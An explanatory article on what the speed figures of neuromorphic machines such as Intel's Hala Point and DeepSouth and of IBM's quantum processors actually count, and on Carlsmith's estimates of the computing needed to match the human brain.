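# Neuromorphic and quantum hardware: what their speed claims measure and whether they change the compute needed for brain-scale AI

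## What do operations per second measure, and what are neuromorphic and quantum computers?

Neuromorphic chips and quantum computers are designed differently from ordinary processors. Neuromorphic chips follow the layout of nervous systems. They keep memory next to the circuits that compute, and they work mainly when a signal arrives. Quantum computers hold information in quantum-mechanical states and compute by changing those states. Researchers and companies hope that each will do some tasks faster, or with less energy, than the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI today. The published speed figures for both look much like those for GPUs.

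Intel rates Hala Point, a neuromorphic research system it delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, at up to 20 quadrillion operations per second, or 20 petaops. Western Sydney University's December 2023 announcement, *World first supercomputer capable of brain-scale simulation being built*, rates DeepSouth, an Australian machine for simulating networks of neurons, at 228 trillion synaptic operations per second. IBM lists its fastest quantum processors, ibm_phoenix and ibm_chicago, at 2.0 million circuit layer operations per second (CLOPS).

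The speed figures for Hala Point, DeepSouth and IBM's quantum processors can't be meaningfully ranked, because each uses a different unit. Intel counts arithmetic operations on 8-bit numbers for Hala Point, the DeepSouth team counts signals delivered through connections between simulated neurons, and IBM counts layers of quantum gates. Hala Point's figure is about 88 times DeepSouth's, and DeepSouth's is more than 100 million times IBM's, but these ratios don't show which machine is faster. None of these figures is in floating-point operations, the unit in which analysts usually state the computing needs of AI.

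The confusion matters most for forecasts. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes classic predictions by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil that depended on when computer hardware would equal the brain. Anyone who reasons this way will take a very large number reported for a machine as a sign that human-level AI is closer. Whether it is closer depends on what the number measures, and on whether the machine changes how much computing such an AI needs or how much time, energy and money that computing takes.

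### Counting arithmetic

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second, while an amount given in FLOP is a total. A job of 10 trillion FLOP takes ten seconds on a chip that sustains 1 trillion FLOP/s.

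Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying each artificial neuron's inputs by weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and adding up the products. One multiplication followed by one addition is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and chip makers usually count it as two operations. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, has a peak rating of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which a contributor to the thread *A100* on Nvidia's developer forum broke down into 156 trillion multiplications and 156 trillion additions. Some count a MAC as one operation instead, so hardware that performs 1 trillion MACs per second can be rated at either 1 or 2 trillion operations per second (TOPS), according to the chip-design company Cadence.

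Ratings also depend on precision, the number of bits that the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can process more of them at a time. Some 16-bit MAC units can split into two 8-bit units, which doubles the rating, and at 2 bits the rating is eight times as high. Cadence adds that eight 2-bit operations are no substitute for one 16-bit operation. The developer tzakharko measured the effect of precision on a phone chip in *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*. The chip's matrix units reached 7.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit floating-point numbers and 13.5 trillion on 8-bit integers, while its general-purpose units reached 1.9 trillion at 32 bits. The same chip can therefore have ratings that differ by a factor of seven. Makers quote integer ratings in TOPS because integer operations are not floating-point operations.

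Zeros complicate the count further. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing to a sum, so hardware that can detect zeros may skip the work. Take a small network layer with four inputs and four outputs. Its 16 weights form a matrix, and half of them are zero, as are two of the inputs:

```
  weights       inputs     outputs

  2 0 1 0         1           2
  0 3 0 1    ×    0     =     1
  1 0 0 2         0           3
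  0 1 4 0         1           0
```

The third output, for example, is 1×1 + 0×0 + 0×0 + 2×1 = 3. Everyone gets the same answer, but the amount of work depends on who is counting:

| What the count includes | Result |
|---|---|
| Every multiplication and every addition | 32 operations |
| Every multiply-accumulate | 16 MACs |
| Only MACs with a nonzero weight | 8 MACs |
| Only MACs with a nonzero weight and a nonzero input | 4 MACs |
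| Additions alone, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing | 4 additions |

If a chip finishes this job in a millionth of a second, its maker can truthfully advertise anything from 4 million to 32 million operations per second.

*The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2025) defines standard terms for these counts. Connection sparsity is the share of weights that are zero, and activation sparsity is the average share of neurons whose output is zero. A dense count includes operations on these zeros, while an effective count leaves them out. Qualcomm (2025) uses "dense" in the same sense for its processors, whose dense TOPS depend on the number of MAC units at a stated precision.

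A maker whose chip performs only the 4 additions may still quote 32 as a dense-equivalent rate. That comparison is reasonable if a rival chip would have to process all the zeros to get the same answer, but it overstates the chip's advantage if the rival could do the job with a smaller network that had few zeros. The gap can be much wider than in this example. If nine-tenths of the weights and nine-tenths of the inputs are zero, spread at random, the dense count is about 100 times the effective count.

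### Peak speed and memory

A chip's peak speed assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy. Its sustained speed is what it achieves on an actual job. Wack (2026) notes in *CLOPS* that supercomputers' peak floating-point rates consistently overstated what whole systems could do, and that the field turned to LINPACK, a benchmark that times a representative workload.

Much of the shortfall comes from memory. Arithmetic units can work only on numbers that have reached them, and memory bandwidth, measured in bytes per second, limits how fast the numbers arrive. Course slides from Stanford (2022) put the A100's memory bandwidth at 2 trillion bytes per second. To keep all its arithmetic units busy at the peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s, the chip must perform 156 operations for every byte it fetches.

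Many jobs fall far short of that. Suppose a network is too large for the chip's small caches and handles one input at a time. Each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations, so the chip performs one operation per byte. Memory bandwidth then limits the A100 to about 2 trillion FLOP/s, less than 1% of its peak. Operators can raise this by processing inputs in batches, so that each fetched weight is used for many inputs, but early inputs must then wait for the batch to fill. Carlsmith, who does his whole analysis in FLOP/s, concedes that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in AI or brain modelling.

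### Neuromorphic chips

In an ordinary computer, a shared channel connects the memory to a separate processor. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) identifies this channel as a bottleneck that also raises energy use. To address this bottleneck, neuromorphic designers spread a chip's memory among many small cores, so that each core holds the weights it needs. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) treats keeping memory and processing together as the defining property of neuromorphic computing.

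The cores communicate in a way based on biology. Neurons, or nerve cells, pass signals to each other through junctions called synapses, some stronger than others. The signal is a spike, a brief electrical pulse that either happens or does not. In a spiking neural network, each model neuron keeps a running total of the spikes it receives, weighted by the strength of the synapses they came through. When the total crosses a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and resets its total. At other times it sends nothing, whereas a neuron in an ordinary network passes on a number at every step.

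On a typical digital neuromorphic chip, a spike travels to a core as a short message that identifies the neuron that sent it. The core looks up that neuron's connections in its own memory and adds the weight of each connection to the receiving neuron's total. Each of these updates is a synaptic operation. Because a spike always has the value 1, the update needs an addition but no multiplication, as in the last row of the table. A spike from a neuron with 1,000 connections causes 1,000 synaptic operations, and a neuron that doesn't spike causes none. The number of operations therefore depends on the input as well as the size of the network, so nobody can calculate it from the network's design alone.

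Some ordinary processors can also skip zeros, so *Neuromorphic Computing* (2025) overstates the contrast when it says that conventional systems keep all their units active whatever the input. Some neuromorphic chips can also run ordinary networks. Intel's figure of 20 petaops is for Hala Point running conventional deep neural networks, with no spikes in the biological sense.

The label "neuromorphic" also covers very different machines. According to Yik and colleagues, when the engineer Carver Mead proposed the term in the 1980s, it referred to circuits that use the physics of silicon to imitate the physics of nerve cells. It now includes IBM's TrueNorth, a fully digital chip that cannot learn, and Intel's Loihi 2, which can adjust its own synapses. SpiNNaker consists of a great many small ARM processors, of the general type found in phones, with hardware for routing spikes between them.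 BrainScaleS-2 does part of its computation in analog circuits, where voltages change continuously and there are no separate arithmetic steps to count.

### Quantum computers

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two, with a number called an amplitude for each. Measuring a qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, and destroys the combination. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each of 00, 01, 10 and 11, and *n* qubits have 2ⁿ. The 120 programmable qubits of ibm_phoenix therefore have about 10³⁶ amplitudes, but measuring all the qubits yields only 120 ordinary bits.

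A gate changes the amplitudes of one or more qubits, usually one or two. A program is a sequence of gates, called a circuit. A layer is a set of gates that act on separate qubits at the same time. IBM describes each run as a cycle of preparing the qubits in a known state, applying the gates, measuring, and resetting. Each run returns one random sample, so users generally repeat the same circuit many times.

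A quantum circuit can put its qubits into an equal combination of every possible input and then apply a function to that combination. Measuring the qubits at this point returns one input at random, along with its result, so the user could have done as well by guessing. Popular accounts are therefore wrong when they say, as they often do, that a quantum computer tries all the answers at once and reads out the right one.

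Quantum algorithms are useful because amplitudes can be negative and so can cancel. The simplest example is a Hadamard gate acting on one qubit. The gate gives a qubit in state 0 the amplitudes 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1, and a qubit in state 1 the amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. After one application to a qubit in state 0, a measurement is equally likely to give 0 or 1. After two applications with no measurement in between, the amplitude of 1 is ½ − ½ = 0 and the amplitude of 0 is ½ + ½ = 1, so a measurement always gives 0. An algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel without knowing the right answer beforehand, and researchers have found how to do this with a large speedup only for certain problems. The best quantum method for searching a million unsorted entries still needs on the order of a thousand steps.

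Qubits are also error-prone. On ibm_phoenix, IBM reports an error rate of about 0.08% per two-qubit gate for the best pair of qubits and 0.35% when gates run together in layers. At the second rate, a circuit with 1,000 such gates has about 3.5 errors on average. Speed is of little use without accuracy, and IBM (2026) publishes a measure of how many operations a machine can run reliably alongside its measure of circuits per second.

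The long-term remedy is error correction, which spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones. The 120 qubits of ibm_phoenix are physical qubits, not logical ones. An error-corrected machine repeatedly measures checks on groups of physical qubits. These checks show where an error has probably occurred but don't reveal the encoded information, so they leave it intact. A classical computer then uses the pattern of failed checks to choose a correction. This computer has to keep pace with the qubits, and IBM's decoding hardware takes under 480 nanoseconds, according to I-Connect007's *IBM Introduces Next-Generation Quantum Processors and Breakthrough Software for Fault-Tolerant Computing*. A logical gate typically takes several rounds of checking, so an error-corrected computer runs more slowly than its physical gate speed would suggest.

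### Running a network and training it

Comparisons with AI must distinguish between running a system and training it. Running it means using a finished network to produce an output. Training means finding the network's weights: the developer runs the network on many examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. According to Carlsmith, the image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, and its training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. At the A100's peak speed, classifying one image would take 32 millionths of a second, and the training would take nearly nine hours.

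Hardware that runs a neural network well may be useless for training one. TrueNorth can run a network but cannot change its weights, so any training has to happen on another machine. Estimates of the brain's computing power cover only the compute needed for running. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, but warns that this does not mean such AI is near, because someone still has to create the software. With present methods, creating it also requires the compute for training.

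The resources needed to train a model and to run it overlap, since training involves a great deal of running. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from about 5 million games against itself, and a chip that played those games more efficiently would have reduced the resources needed for that part of training.

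## How much computing does a human brain do?

Nobody has measured how much computing a human brain does. *Brain performance in FLOPS* (AI Impacts, 2015), a survey of the literature, reports published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s for the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activity. The estimates vary partly because neurons are not fully understood and partly because researchers have estimated different things. A machine that can do everything a person can do may need far less computing than a model that copies what each cell, or each molecule, does.

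Carlsmith's 2020 report estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, such as reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that wanted to forecast when advanced AI might arrive. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is plausibly enough. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this and that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures.

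### What the figures mean

Carlsmith treats his figures as amounts of computing that would be enough with the right software, and he explains this with an analogy. Suppose a town wants to build a brick bridge and has one old bridge to learn from. If the old bridge is brick, the number of bricks in it is certainly enough, though a better design might need fewer. If the old bridge is steel, the town can still work out how many bricks would do the same job, but it makes no sense to ask how many bricks the old bridge contains.

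As far as anyone knows, the brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is not its speed. It is also not necessarily the minimum needed to match the brain, because a better design might do the same tasks with less computing.

We also can't tell from these figures which actual computers would be sufficient. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and communication to keep all the arithmetic units busy, and says that a real machine would have to meet those requirements too. Four of Nvidia's A100 chips have a combined peak rating above 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But a model that stored one byte for each of the brain's synapses would need at least 100 terabytes, which is the memory of more than 1,000 A100s. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strengths of the synapses in his brain simulation, so his program regenerated the connections at every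 time step.

### Counting spikes through synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. He reasons that a process inside a cell affects those abilities only through the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the cell's other details.

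The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Estimates of its computing also depend on how often a spike arrives at each synapse. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several earlier estimates used 100 as the average. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Average rates from recordings may also be too high, since electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

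Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. Each of these events corresponds to one synaptic operation on a neuromorphic chip. Converting them to FLOP/s requires deciding how much arithmetic to count per event. In the simplest model, each event is a single addition, as on the chip. That takes one FLOP, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit precision would be enough. But in a real neuron, the effect of a spike builds up and fades over several milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose 2010 estimate Carlsmith uses as a guide, allowed 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 FLOP per event, which leaves some room for other complications.

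| Synapses | Spikes per second at each | FLOP per spike | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom. Uncertainty about the number of synapses accounts for a factor of 10, uncertainty about firing rates for another 10, and the choice of synapse model for the remaining 100. If neurons averaged 10 spikes per second, which some of the experts thought realistic, the top would rise to 10¹⁸.

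The model must also work out when each neuron fires. There are at least 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem a minor cost. But many models update every neuron at each time step, often 1,000 times per second or more, whether or not a spike has arrived. The total then depends on the choice of neuron model:

| Model of a neuron | Arithmetic per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
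|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an ordinary neural network | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 FLOP every millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network that imitates a detailed model of a cortical neuron | About 10 million FLOP every millisecond | 10²¹ |

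Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary, so he again sets his upper limit at 10¹⁷. He expects learning to fit within the same range. The usual training method for artificial networks, for instance, takes only about twice the arithmetic of running a fixed network. He also expects the brain's other chemical signals to add little, because most are slow or rare, or act on whole groups of cells.

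This calculation is an effective count, because it assumes that silent synapses need no computation. A dense count, which updates all 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond, gives 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and each update could take several FLOP. Carlsmith regards skipping silent synapses as an engineering problem, but some brain simulations update them all, so their compute figures are much higher.

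### Could a single neuron do far more?

The last row of the neuron table is the most serious challenge to Carlsmith's range. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. At that rate 10¹¹ neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or two million times Carlsmith's central figure. When the team removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough.

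Carlsmith takes this as a sign of possible hidden complexity, but not as strong evidence. Beniaguev's team thought a smaller network might well do the same job, and theirs may predict voltages and spike times more precisely than the brain's tasks require. A system can also be hard to predict without being good at computing, like a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast. The team proposed testing the neuron's abilities directly by teaching a living cortical neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the higher figure. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

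The structure of neurons also provides an argument for lower figures. A neuron receives most of its signals on branching fibres called dendrites, and each branch may process its own inputs before passing on the result. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and each addition takes one FLOP and the decision to fire takes 10, the total is 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among 10 branches that each make a similar decision raises the total only to 1,120 FLOP. A neuron cannot have more branches than inputs, so this processing can't add very much. The argument is weaker if most synapses are silent most of the time, because a model that recomputed 100 or 1,000 branches at every time step could then need 100 or 1,000 times as much computation as one that only counted spikes.

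Experiments haven't settled whether simple models capture what neurons do. One review that Carlsmith cites found that such models could predict 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex. But those experiments injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, where most of the suspected complexity lies.

### Estimates from vision, energy and communication

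The other three methods avoid modelling every neuron. Carlsmith gives the results of each in a companion summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020).

The functional method estimates how much computing a program needs to do the work of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole, but its results hardly constrain the answer. Hans Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations per second would match the retina. The brain is 1,000 to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does more. Estimates based on deep networks that predict the retina's output give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A similar calculation from image classifiers and the visual cortex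 gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith admits that two of its inputs are "very made-up".

The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, according to which erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Ordinary arithmetic circuits erase bits as they work, so an ideal computer with the same power supply could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, about 10²¹ if each erased eight, and about 10¹⁹ with current designs for multiplier circuits.

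This limit isn't a strict ceiling on the computing needed to match the brain, because in theory a system can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thinks it's unlikely that matching the brain would take more computing than the limit. Several experts were confident that the number of bits the brain could erase far exceeds the number of FLOP needed to match it, and most of his other estimates are below the limit.

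The communication method measures how fast signals move. Computer engineers use traversed edges per second (TEPS) to rate how quickly a machine can search a random network of points and links. AI Impacts counted each spike through a synapse as one traversed edge, which gave the brain 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

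This is weak support for the mechanistic estimate, since both begin by counting spikes through synapses. Only the ratio is new, and it reflects how engineers chose to balance those eight supercomputers, which may not apply to brains. Christiano compared communication capacities in a different way and found the brain no better than an Nvidia V100, a GPU that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. His result is at least 100 times lower than AI Impacts'. Carlsmith had not checked either calculation.

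### Quantum effects in the brain

All these estimates would miss something important if the brain were a quantum computer. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, contribute to conscious thought. If they are right, ordinary computers might be badly suited to reproducing what the brain does, and counting spikes would not measure how much computing it takes.

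The main objection to the hypothesis that the brain uses quantum computation is decoherence. Contact with the surroundings destroys combinations of quantum states, and the brain is warm, wet and crowded. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 1999 that such combinations would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in neurons and microtubules. The processes involved in thinking take a thousandth to a tenth of a second, so they would disappear at least ten billion times too fast to play a part. Hameroff and others dispute Tegmark's assumptions, but nobody has shown that the brain uses quantum computation for any task. Carlsmith leaves the hypothesis aside and considers only non-quantum computers.

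### Estimates since 2025

Newer estimates have not narrowed Carlsmith's range, and some build on it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises his 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to about 3 × 10¹⁶, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient, and allows for an error of up to 100 times in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ as a reference unit, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and notes that the question "has no canonical answer".

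*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, largely because it uses the fastest rate at which a neuron could fire, 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 times per second, the same formula gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Emulating a brain raises the computing requirement because an emulation must produce the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), who draw this distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. They cite a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom with figures for a human brain from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. Participants in a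 workshop behind that roadmap thought three levels of detail most plausible, and AI Impacts lists the corresponding estimates as 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. These estimates don't contradict Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, since a machine could match a person's abilities without copying the brain's inner workings.

More computing power would not settle which level of detail is right. The main obstacle to better emulations is a shortage of experimental data, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the emulation report. No one has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain, not even in a worm with about 300 neurons.

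### Four meanings of "brain-scale"

Makers who call a machine brain-scale may mean that it has as many model neurons as a brain (about 86 billion for a human), that it has as many synapses, that it performs as many operations per second, or that it can do what a brain can do. A machine can meet one of these standards and miss the others by a wide margin.

The number of operations is the hardest standard to define. Carlsmith points out that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" might mean the computing needed to match the brain's abilities by any method, by brain-like methods only, or with software that engineers could realistically create, and each meaning would give a different number.

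A 2024 simulation from Fudan University was brain-scale in its number of neurons, but not in its synapses, speed or abilities. The team used 14,000 GPUs to model all 86 billion neurons of a human brain, as Schons recounts in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Each model neuron had only about 600 synapses on average, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. "Brain-scale" can also refer to raw computing speed, and four A100 GPUs can exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second without modelling any neurons.

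## What do the speed figures of neuromorphic machines count?

Makers of neuromorphic machines often state speed in synaptic operations per second. How much work one operation involves depends on the model of the neuron, and the most common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its running total, V, stands for the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. At every time step, typically a millisecond, V leaks away a little and then grows by the weights of the synapses at which a spike has just arrived:

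```
V(t+1) = λ·V(t) + w₁·s₁(t) + w₂·s₂(t) + … + wₙ·sₙ(t)
```

The leak factor λ is slightly below 1, w₁ is the weight of the first synapse, and s₁ is 1 if a spike has arrived there and 0 if not. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back to zero. With a leak factor of 0.9, a threshold of 1 and a synapse weight of 0.4, three spikes in a row bring V to 0.4, 0.76 and 1.08, so the neuron fires. If two steps without a spike come before the third spike, V reaches only 0.95 and the neuron does not fire.

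### The work behind one spike

A spike from a neuron with 1,000 connections causes 1,000 synaptic operations, each a single addition. The leak is extra work, which *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* (2022) counts as one multiply-accumulate (MAC) per neuron at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With millisecond steps, the 1,000 receiving neurons need a million MACs per second for the leak. If each has 1,000 synapses, and a spike reaches each synapse once per second, they also need a million synaptic operations per second. A speed given in synaptic operations would then leave out half of the operations.

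Neuromorphic machines can avoid some work when no spikes are coming in. Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester, interviewed in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), puts processors to sleep at those times. But the neurons may still need regular updates. On SpiNNaker2, a chip that TU Dresden and Manchester developed together, spikes trigger the work at the synapses, while the neurons update at fixed intervals (Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *SpiNNaker2*).

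*SPEAR* (2025), a paper on shrinking spiking networks, counts a network's synaptic operations by multiplying each neuron's number of spikes by its number of outgoing connections and adding up the results. A network of a billion neurons with 1,000 connections each performs 1 trillion synaptic operations per second if the neurons fire once per second on average, and 100 trillion if they fire 100 times per second. With 10,000 connections each, both figures are ten times as high. The count also depends on the input, so *SPEAR* averages it over a set of examples.

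A published rate can therefore be either the most that the circuits can handle when all are busy or the work that a network of a certain size would need at an assumed firing rate.

The amount of work in one synaptic operation also varies. *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits* (2019) defines a synaptic operation in a network without spikes as one MAC, but a spiking network may need several spikes to do the work of one MAC. For example, a network that represents 0.7 by seven spikes in ten time steps performs seven synaptic operations where an ordinary network multiplies once. Intel's Loihi 2 chip can avoid this with graded spikes, which carry a whole number. According to Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, the chip multiplies that number by the weight of each synapse, so one synaptic operation is then a full MAC.

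### Hala Point's stated capacity

Intel's Hala Point, announced in April 2024, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. It can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and it draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel gives three speeds: over 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second, over 240 trillion neuron operations per second, and up to 20 petaops on conventional deep neural networks.

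The synapse rate only makes sense as the maximum rate the circuits can handle. Spread over 128 billion synapses, 380 trillion operations per second would mean nearly 3,000 spikes per second at each synapse. Carlsmith estimates 0.1 to 1 spikes per second for the brain. At one spike per second, a network that filled the machine would perform 128 billion synaptic operations per second. Intel also says Hala Point can run a full-size spiking network 20 times faster than a human brain, which would raise this to about 2.6 trillion, less than 1% of the stated rate.

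The number of synapses is a best case too. Each Loihi 2 core has up to 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses, so Hala Point's 140,544 cores have up to about 18 gigabytes in total, or little more than one bit for each of the 128 billion synapses. If every synapse needed its own 8-bit weight, the machine could hold at most about 18 billion of them.

### Where the 20 petaops come from

Twenty petaops is about 53 times the stated synapse rate. Intel's announcement has no conversion between the two figures, but a footnote to the efficiency claim describes a test that probably produced both the efficiency figure and the 20 petaops. Intel's engineers fed random noise to a network of 14,784 layers with 2,048 neurons in each. They had removed nine-tenths of the network's connections (10:1 sparsity). Its sigma-delta neurons compute graded values, like those in an ordinary network, but send a message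 only when the value has changed significantly. About 10% of the neurons were active.

Each layer could have 2,048 × 2,048 connections, or about 4.2 million, for a total of about 62 billion across the network. Pruning leaves 6.2 billion. With a tenth of the neurons active, one pass through the network needs about 620 million MACs, a hundredth of the dense count. *NeuroBench* (2023), an earlier version of the benchmark by Yik and colleagues, defines the dense count as the number of operations when every weight and activation is set to 1.

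Several conventions could turn a synapse rate into 20 petaops. The table gives the number of synapses that Hala Point would have had to process per second under each one:

| What the 20 petaops include | If a MAC counts as two operations | If a MAC counts as one |
|---|---|---|
| No skipped operations | 10,000 trillion | 20,000 trillion |
| Either the pruned connections or the inactive neurons | 1,000 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
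| Both the pruned connections and the inactive neurons | 100 trillion | 200 trillion |

Only the figures in the last row are below 380 trillion. So unless Hala Point can process synapses much faster than Intel claims, the 20 petaops must be a dense-equivalent rate that includes both kinds of zeros. The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point "Supercomputer"* (2024) describes the figure similarly, as "an equivalent of 20 petaops" on sparse networks.

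On this reading, Hala Point processed 100 to 200 trillion synapses per second in the test, with one multiplication and one addition for each. That is 200 to 400 trillion arithmetic operations per second, similar to the peak rating of one A100. However, the A100's rating is for 16-bit floating-point numbers, while Hala Point used 8-bit integers.

A dense-equivalent rate is a fair comparison only if a rival chip would have to process the zeros too. Intel's test can't settle that. It used random noise, which has no right answers, so it can't show whether a network with so few connections would be accurate, or whether a much smaller dense network would do equally well. Hala Point couldn't have stored the network before pruning, because the 62 billion 8-bit weights would have taken up 62 gigabytes.

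The dense-equivalent rate also depends on 10% of the neurons being active. Sigma-delta neurons send few messages when the input hardly changes, as in a video of an empty room, and more when it changes a lot. If 30% of the neurons were active and processing synapses were the bottleneck, each pass would take three times as long. The dense-equivalent rate would fall to about 7 petaops, although the circuits would still process as many synapses per second.

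Intel claims that Hala Point performs more than 15 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), but dividing 20 petaops by the machine's maximum power of 2,600 watts gives 7.7 TOPS/W. The two figures would agree if Hala Point drew about 1,300 watts during the test. Or Intel may have measured its best efficiency and its best speed in separate runs. The announcement includes no power reading that would settle this.

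News coverage has reported Hala Point's 20 petaops alongside figures in a different unit. Live Science's *Intel unveils largest-ever AI 'neuromorphic computer' that mimics the human brain* warned that neuromorphic machines are hard to compare with supercomputers, but mentioned that the supercomputer Trinity runs at about 20 petaFLOPS. Trinity's figure counts floating-point operations, while Hala Point's counts 8-bit operations, most of which the machine appears to have skipped.

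The test network had about 30 million neurons, or 2.6% of Hala Point's capacity. When Hala Point arrived at Sandia, researchers there had no ready-made programs for a machine that large. Craig Vineyard, who leads the work, said in Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* that his team had been developing algorithms to use it efficiently.

### DeepSouth

DeepSouth is made of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), commercial chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture, so its designers can add new neuron models and learning rules without making a new chip. According to Western Sydney University's *ICNS to build brain-scale supercomputer*, the machine can emulate networks of spiking neurons at 228 trillion synaptic operations per second.

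The university doesn't explain how it arrived at this number, and outsiders can't reconstruct the calculation because the announcement leaves out the number of FPGAs, the amount of memory and the size of the network. Data Center Dynamics' *Western Sydney University to get DeepSouth neuromorphic supercomputer in 2024* also reported that the team had shared little about the hardware.

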